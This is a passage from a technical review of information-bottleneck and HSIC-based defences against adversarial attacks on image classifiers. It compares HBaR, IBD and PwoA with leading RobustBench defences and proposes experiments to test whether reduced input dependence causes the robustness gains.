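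The advantage was larger on ImageNet, where IBD beat RSLAD by 2.59 points at a radius of 2/255 and 1.21 at 4/255. IBD's clean accuracy was about 1.5 points lower in both cases, so part of its advantage could come from trading clean accuracy for robust accuracy.

The teacher's role is clearest when the student never trains on adversarial examples. In that setting, IBD reached 25.49% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, while Kuang and colleagues' HBaR and CEB networks scored 0%. The IBD student's robustness came from its teacher, which had already been adversarially trained.

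### Adding a second teacher

Takahashi and colleagues keep IBD's robust teacher and add a clean one, trained only on unperturbed images. In their "joint" version, the student matches the features of both teachers. Compared with their own run of IBD under the same settings, this raised clean accuracy from 83.25% to 84.02%, with a negligible change in robust accuracy, from 51.81% to 51.89%. The gain in clean accuracy comes from the added teacher, not from lower dependence on the input.

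They judge each method by the harmonic mean of its clean and robust accuracy, which is low if either one is low. The joint method scores 64.16 and IBD scores 63.96. But in their appendix, IBD scores 64.19 when the weight on attacked images is reduced from 0.9 to 0.85. Changing that one number in IBD raised the score as much as adding a second teacher, which makes training take about 1.5 times as long.

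Their experiments also cast doubt on whether the attention module in IBD helps. Under one training setup, its weights soon became equal, so it no longer selected any layers. Removing it left clean accuracy at 83.25% and raised robust accuracy from 51.81% to 51.93%. Kuang and colleagues had found that attention did half a point better than a fixed matching of layers.

### Pruning a robust network

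Jian and colleagues use HBaR for a different purpose, which is to prune a network that has already had adversarial training. Pruning removes most of the network's weights so that it can run on a small device. When they pruned half the weights of a robust CIFAR-100 network without adversarial examples or any special precautions, its accuracy under AutoAttack fell to zero.

PwoA prunes a network without adversarial examples and trains the smaller network on the sum of two losses. One encourages the smaller network's output probabilities to match those of the original network on clean images, and the other contains HBaR's two HSIC terms. Its reported robustness is comparable to or better than that of methods that use adversarial examples during pruning, and it reportedly trains four to seven times faster.

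The method saves time by avoiding adversarial examples, which it could do with either loss. The first loss is an obvious source of the robustness, because the original network's probabilities carry over some of what it learned in adversarial training. Jian and colleagues conclude from an ablation that the HSIC terms add to this robustness. Some of their starting networks came from Wang and colleagues, who developed HBaR, so those networks may already have been trained with HSIC terms. The penalty therefore has a practical use as a supplement in pruning, but the method still requires a network that has already been adversarially trained.

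### Comparison with leading defences

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defence, because AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* lists three RobustBench results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255: 71.1% and 70.7% from 2023, and 66.1% from 2021. Such a short list may well omit higher scores.

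None of those three defences uses an HSIC or information bottleneck penalty. All of them use a WideResNet-70-16, which is much larger than the networks in the HBaR experiments, and they train it on images produced by generative models as well as on real photographs. HBaR's best CIFAR-10 result is 53.53%, and IBD's is 57.18%. These gaps, which run from about 9 to 18 points, mostly reflect differences in size and data, so they don't measure the value of the penalty. Comparisons that change one ingredient at a time are more useful:

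| Change | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Feature matching added to robust soft labels, ResNet-18 | 51.48% → 52.11% | 0.6 |
| HBaR added to TRADES, WideResNet-28-10 | 52.71% → 53.53% | 0.8 |
| ResNet-18 replaced by WideResNet-28-10, both with TRADES | 49.38% → 52.71% | 3.3 |
| True labels replaced by robust soft labels, ResNet-18 | 48.35% → 52.11% | 3.8 |
| Extra unlabelled photographs, WideResNet-28-10 | 52.71% → 59.53% | 6.8 |
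| 100 million synthetic images, ResNet-18 | 49.58% → 58.50% | 8.9 |

The last two rows compare networks from different studies with different training recipes, so their gains are only approximate. Even so, extra data improves robustness roughly ten times as much as either form of the penalty. It also takes far more resources, whereas HBaR needs no new images and little extra computation, so a gain of 0.8 points might be worth having.

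There is some evidence that the improvement might disappear in a stronger system, which would make it matter much less. Kuang and colleagues tested IBD on a larger student, WideResNet-34-10, with and without adversarial weight perturbation, a technique that perturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs during training. IBD's lead over its best rival, another distillation method, shrank from 1.20 points without the technique to 0.24 points with it. HBaR's gains were also largest on the weakest baselines. Adding the HSIC terms to a large network trained on synthetic images would directly test whether they still help in a stronger system.

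## Is reduced dependence what causes the gains?

The published experiments don't show that reduced dependence causes the gains, and HBaR's measurements are evidence against that explanation. On CIFAR-10, the HBaR network has higher accuracy under PGD than an ordinary network, but also higher dependence between the input and the last hidden layer. On MNIST, the penalty can remove over 90% of the measured dependence while accuracy under PGD stays at 0%.

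Comparing networks trained with and without the penalty can show whether it affects accuracy under attack, but not whether reduced dependence is the cause. The penalty may also change the size of the activations, how tightly each class clusters and how useful the gradients are to an attacker, and any of these could affect that accuracy.

### Removing parts of the loss

Wang and colleagues trained networks on clean images with different parts of the HBaR loss removed. They measured HSIC at the last hidden layer, and accuracy under 40 steps of PGD on MNIST and 20 steps on CIFAR-10:

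| Dataset | Loss | $\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z)$ | $\mathrm{HSIC}(Y,Z)$ | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Cross-entropy only | 45.29 | 8.73 | 99.23% | 0.00% |
| | HSIC terms only | 16.45 | 8.65 | 30.08% | 9.47% |
| | Cross-entropy and dependence penalty | 0.00 | 0.00 | 11.38% | 10.00% |
| | Cross-entropy and label term | 56.38 | 9.00 | 99.33% | 0.00% |
| | All three | 15.68 | 8.89 | 98.90% | 8.33% |
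| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy only | 3.45 | 4.76 | 95.32% | 8.57% |
| | HSIC terms only | 44.37 | 8.72 | 19.30% | 8.58% |
| | Cross-entropy and dependence penalty | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.03% | 10.10% |
| | Cross-entropy and label term | 43.71 | 8.93 | 95.50% | 1.90% |
| | All three | 6.07 | 8.30 | 95.35% | 34.85% |

These are probably values of normalised HSIC, since plain HSIC could not be this large.

The CIFAR-10 results are mixed evidence that reduced dependence causes the gains. Adding the dependence penalty to a network that already has the label term cuts $\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z)$ from 43.71 to 6.07 and raises accuracy under PGD from 1.90% to 34.85%. But the ordinary network has an even lower $\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z)$, 3.45, and only 8.57% accuracy under PGD, so low dependence on the input is not enough for robustness.

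On MNIST, HBaR has lower input dependence than ordinary training (15.68 versus 45.29). But its accuracy of 8.33% is below chance, so there is hardly any gain for reduced dependence to explain.

Without the label term, the penalty at these weights drives both HSIC values to zero, and the network gives almost the same answer for every image. The networks trained on the HSIC terms alone are also inaccurate, but probably because their outputs aren't matched to the right classes. Their label dependence is close to the maximum, which suggests that the last hidden layer separates the classes well. However, Ma and colleagues found that HSIC training doesn't determine which output stands for which class, and these networks have no cross-entropy loss to do so.

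The cross-entropy loss also affects how much the penalty reduces dependence. With the same HSIC weights on CIFAR-10, $\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z)$ is 6.07 with cross-entropy and 44.37 without it.

### Do the two terms work together?

Wang and colleagues attribute these results to the dependence penalty and the label term together. The penalty makes the network less sensitive to its input, and the label term makes the layer keep the information needed for classification. On their account, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network is fragile despite its low input dependence because its label dependence is also low, at 4.76.

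Their plots of training fit this description. In the HBaR networks, dependence on both the input and the label rises at first, then dependence on the input falls while dependence on the label stays high. However, Ma and colleagues also saw input dependence drop quickly and label dependence rise in networks trained without a defence, so such a drop is not by itself a sign of robustness.

If the joint explanation is right, then among networks with similar label dependence, those with lower input dependence should be more robust. Wang and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with a range of penalty weights and a fixed label weight of 0.05, which allows a check:

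| Penalty weight $\lambda_x$ | $\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z)$ | $\mathrm{HSIC}(Y,Z)$ | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.71 | 8.93 | 95.50% | 1.90% |
| 0.003 | 41.95 | 8.90 | 95.51% | 3.98% |
| 0.004 | 30.12 | 8.77 | 95.45% | 5.23% |
| 0.005 | 11.56 | 8.45 | 95.44% | 23.73% |
| 0.006 | 6.07 | 8.30 | 95.35% | 34.85% |
| 0.007 | 4.81 | 8.24 | 95.13% | 15.80% |
| 0.008 | 4.44 | 8.21 | 95.13% | 8.43% |
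| 0.009 | 3.96 | 8.14 | 94.70% | 10.83% |
| 0.01 | 4.09 | 7.87 | 92.33% | 2.90% |

The pattern holds up to a weight of 0.006 and then reverses. Raising the weight to 0.007 lowers input dependence further and barely changes label dependence or clean accuracy, but accuracy under PGD falls by more than half. At 0.008, accuracy under PGD is 8.43%, about the same as for ordinary training. Since the gain disappears while dependence is still falling, reduced dependence can't fully explain it. The results have no standard deviations, so some of the drop in accuracy could be variation between training runs, but then the peak of 34.85% could also be partly luck.

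The MNIST results separate dependence from robustness more clearly, because weaker penalties did not make the network collapse. All seven of these networks classified at least 98.9% of clean images correctly:

| $\lambda_x$ | $\lambda_y$ | PGD accuracy | $\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z)$ | $\mathrm{HSIC}(Y,Z)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 45.29 | 8.73 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 0% | 21.71 | 8.01 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0% | 5.82 | 6.57 |
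| 0.01 | 0 | 0% | 3.22 | 4.28 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0% | 10.44 | 8.51 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 5.00% | 16.13 | 8.90 |
| 1 | 50 | 8.33% | 15.68 | 8.89 |

With a weight of 0.01 and no label term, the penalty removes 93% of the measured dependence on the input. The network still classifies 99.13% of clean images correctly, but PGD reduces its accuracy to zero. This is close to a direct test of whether reducing dependence makes the network robust, and the result is negative.

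One possible reply is that label dependence also fell, from 8.73 to 4.28. But the network with weights of 0.001 and 0.01 also has zero accuracy under PGD, even though its label dependence of 8.51 is not far below the best HBaR network's 8.89 and its input dependence is lower (10.44 against 15.68). The joint explanation could still be right if robustness requires label dependence very close to the maximum, but then the label term would account for much of the gain.

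All these values are for the last hidden layer, but the penalty applies to every layer. Dependence in earlier layers might correlate better with robustness, so a full test should measure it there too.

### Other explanations for the CIFAR-10 gain

One rival explanation is that the penalty helps to cluster each class, and that its comparison with the input is incidental. If the reported values are normalised HSIC, they can't exceed the number of independent directions in which the kernel table $K_Z$ varies after centring:

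$$\mathrm{nHSIC}(X,Z) = \mathrm{tr}\big(\tilde K_X\tilde K_Z\big) \le \mathrm{tr}\big(\tilde K_Z\big) \le \mathrm{rank}\big(\bar K_Z\big)$$

If a layer mapped every image of a class to a single point, only ten points would remain, and the rank and $\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z)$ would both be at most nine. The CIFAR-10 network trained with only the label term has an $\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z)$ of 43.71, so images of the same class must still differ in its last hidden layer. HBaR's value of 6.07 is compatible with ten tight clusters, and the penalty may simply have completed the clustering that the label term began.

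Researchers could test whether reduced dependence causes the gains by replacing HBaR's dependence penalty with a term that pulls each class's representations together without comparing them with inputs, such as CEB's distance to the class mean. They should weight this term so that the spread within each class matches HBaR's. If robust accuracy also matched, a penalty on input dependence would be unnecessary.

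A placebo penalty would be a more general test. At each training step, the trainer would shuffle the inputs within the batch before computing the penalty, so that it compares most representations with the wrong image. Averaged over all shuffles, the normalised penalty becomes

$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}\big(\tilde K_X\big)\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\tilde K_Z\big)}{m-1}$$

A placebo penalty still pushes the network to make its representations smaller and less varied, but it does not measure their dependence on the input. If the placebo improved robustness as much as the real penalty at a comparable strength, reduced dependence would not be the cause of the gains.

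It is easier to check whether the penalty only shrinks the activations, which can lower HSIC without any loss of information. Ma and colleagues mention that the kernel width is commonly set from the median distance between data points. If the width for the representations is set this way, it scales with the activations, so rescaling them does not change HSIC. If penalised and unpenalised networks then had the same HSIC, the penalty would have changed only the scale of the activations.

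The penalty could also weaken PGD by changing the scale of the class scores. An evaluator can check this by dividing the scores by several constants before attacking, or by using the CW loss. If the gain in robustness is real, it should remain under both tests.

The classes could also have moved further apart, leaving a wider margin for the attacker to cross. Measuring how far an attack moves the representation, relative to the representation's overall spread, would help distinguish this explanation from the proposed mechanism. Under the proposed mechanism, this relative movement should be smaller. If it stayed the same while robust accuracy rose, wider margins would be the better explanation.

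The gain may come partly from gradient obfuscation. The label term alone lowers accuracy under PGD from 8.57% to 1.90%, which could mean that the network is less robust or that its gradients are more useful to the attacker. Wang and colleagues tested HBaR with and without each term only under PGD. Running AutoAttack with many restarts on all five CIFAR-10 networks would show how much of the gap between 1.90% and 34.85% remains. If the gap closed, there would be no gain to attribute to reduced dependence.

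Some of these checks don't require training a new network. *HBaR*, the code repository of Northeastern University's SPIRAL research group, includes networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 trained with the penalty on clean images only.

### The missing measurement in adversarial training

The gains in adversarial training are more trustworthy, and one set of MNIST results gives good evidence that the penalty itself contributes. Wang and colleagues kept the label weight at 0.0002 and varied only the penalty weight:

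| Penalty weight $\lambda_x$ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 98.90% | 90.56% |
| 0.0006 | 98.91% | 90.72% |
| 0.0008 | 98.94% | 91.07% |
| 0.001 | 98.92% | 91.37% |

Robust accuracy rises at every step, while clean accuracy barely changes. With a label weight of 0.0005, the benefit levels off, with accuracy staying between 91.14% and 91.43% for penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.0025.

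The results for adversarial training do not include HSIC values, so it is unclear whether the penalty lowered dependence in these networks, in which layers, or by how much. The clean-training results include dependence measurements, but their robustness figures come from a weaker attack. Computing HSIC for the adversarially trained networks would take little effort and would test the proposed mechanism in the setting where the gains are most credible.

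### Do adversarially trained networks contain less information about the input?

If reducing dependence were an important route to robustness, we might expect adversarial training to reduce it too. The evidence seems contradictory. *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability* (Terzi et al., 2021) reports that adversarial training lowers the Fisher information that representations contain about the input. But *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom et al., 2019) finds that the representations of adversarially trained networks are easier to invert. Searching for an image with the same representation as a given photograph produces a recognisable copy in these networks, but usually not in ordinary ones.

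Both results can be true because they concern different properties. Fisher information measures how sharply a representation responds to tiny changes, while a recognisable reconstruction requires the representation to record the large, visible features of the image.

A small example makes the difference concrete. Let an input have two independent Gaussian coordinates, a prominent one, $x_1$, with standard deviation 5 and a faint one, $x_2$, with standard deviation 0.5. Each of two layers has two outputs, with independent Gaussian noise of variance 1 added to each:

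| Measure | Layer A: $(0.2x_1,\ 10x_2)$ | Layer B: $(x_1,\ 0.5x_2)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher information | 100 | 1.25 |
| Mutual information with the input | 2.85 bits | 2.39 bits |
| Share of input variance lost in the best reconstruction | 50% | 5% |
| HSIC, linear kernels | 31 | 625 |
| Normalised HSIC, linear kernels, negligible $\varepsilon$ | 1.46 | 1.02 |

Like an adversarially trained network, layer B responds only weakly to the faint coordinate, which an attacker could change easily. Its Fisher information is 80 times lower than layer A's, and its mutual information is slightly lower. Yet layer B allows a much better reconstruction of the input, because $x_1$ accounts for 99% of the input's variance.

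Plain and normalised HSIC rank the two layers in opposite orders. Plain HSIC is 20 times higher for layer B, the robust layer, because it gives more weight to the coordinate that varies most, although the total variance of the outputs is nearly the same in both layers. A plain HSIC penalty would therefore favour the fragile layer. Normalised HSIC is lower for layer B, so a normalised penalty would favour the robust one. Whether a robust network "depends less" on its input can thus change with the measure, even between two forms of HSIC.

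This also helps explain why Zhu and colleagues estimated more mutual information in the class scores of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks than in those of ordinary ones. Their estimator may respond mainly to dependence that is easy to detect, and prominent features are easier to detect than faint ones.

More recent measurements don't settle whether reduced dependence causes the gains. Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, trained a small tanh network on a mixture of clean and FGSM images from MNIST, at radii of 0.01, 0.1 and 1. They estimated the mutual information between the input and the last hidden layer by sorting the output of each of the layer's 20 units into 30 bins. The estimates barely differed between the three radii.

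The method may not have been able to detect a difference. Twenty units with 30 bins each have about $3.5\times10^{29}$ possible combinations. If nearly every image has its own combination, the estimate is close to the logarithm of the number of images, however the network was trained. Goldfeld and colleagues found that their binned estimates levelled off at the entropy of the dataset for the same reason.

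Westphal and colleagues propose a different measure, based on how much information an input's features contain about the network's correct predictions. For each feature, they add the information in that feature alone to the information in all the other features together, then average these totals and halve the result. A high value means that the predictions rely on individually informative features rather than on combinations of features. The measure stayed high at a radius of 1 and fell quickly when training went well. They present it as an indicator of vulnerability to attack.

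The experiment doesn't establish that link. At a radius of 1, FGSM turns every pixel with a nonzero gradient fully black or fully white, which destroys the original image. The high value may therefore reflect a network that failed to learn. Westphal and colleagues don't describe testing all three networks under the same attack, which could separate poor learning from poor robustness. Their measure also compares input features with the network's predictions, so it doesn't show how much information a hidden layer contains.

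The results also depend on the estimator. When they repeated their experiments on undefended CIFAR-10 networks with two other estimators, neither their measure nor ordinary mutual information gave interpretable results.

A better comparison would be to train the same architecture with and without adversarial examples and compute plain HSIC, normalised HSIC and Fisher information for every layer. If adversarial training raised either form of HSIC while making the network more robust, lowering that form could not be necessary for robustness. If adversarial training lowered it, the drop might still be a side effect, which the placebo penalty could test.
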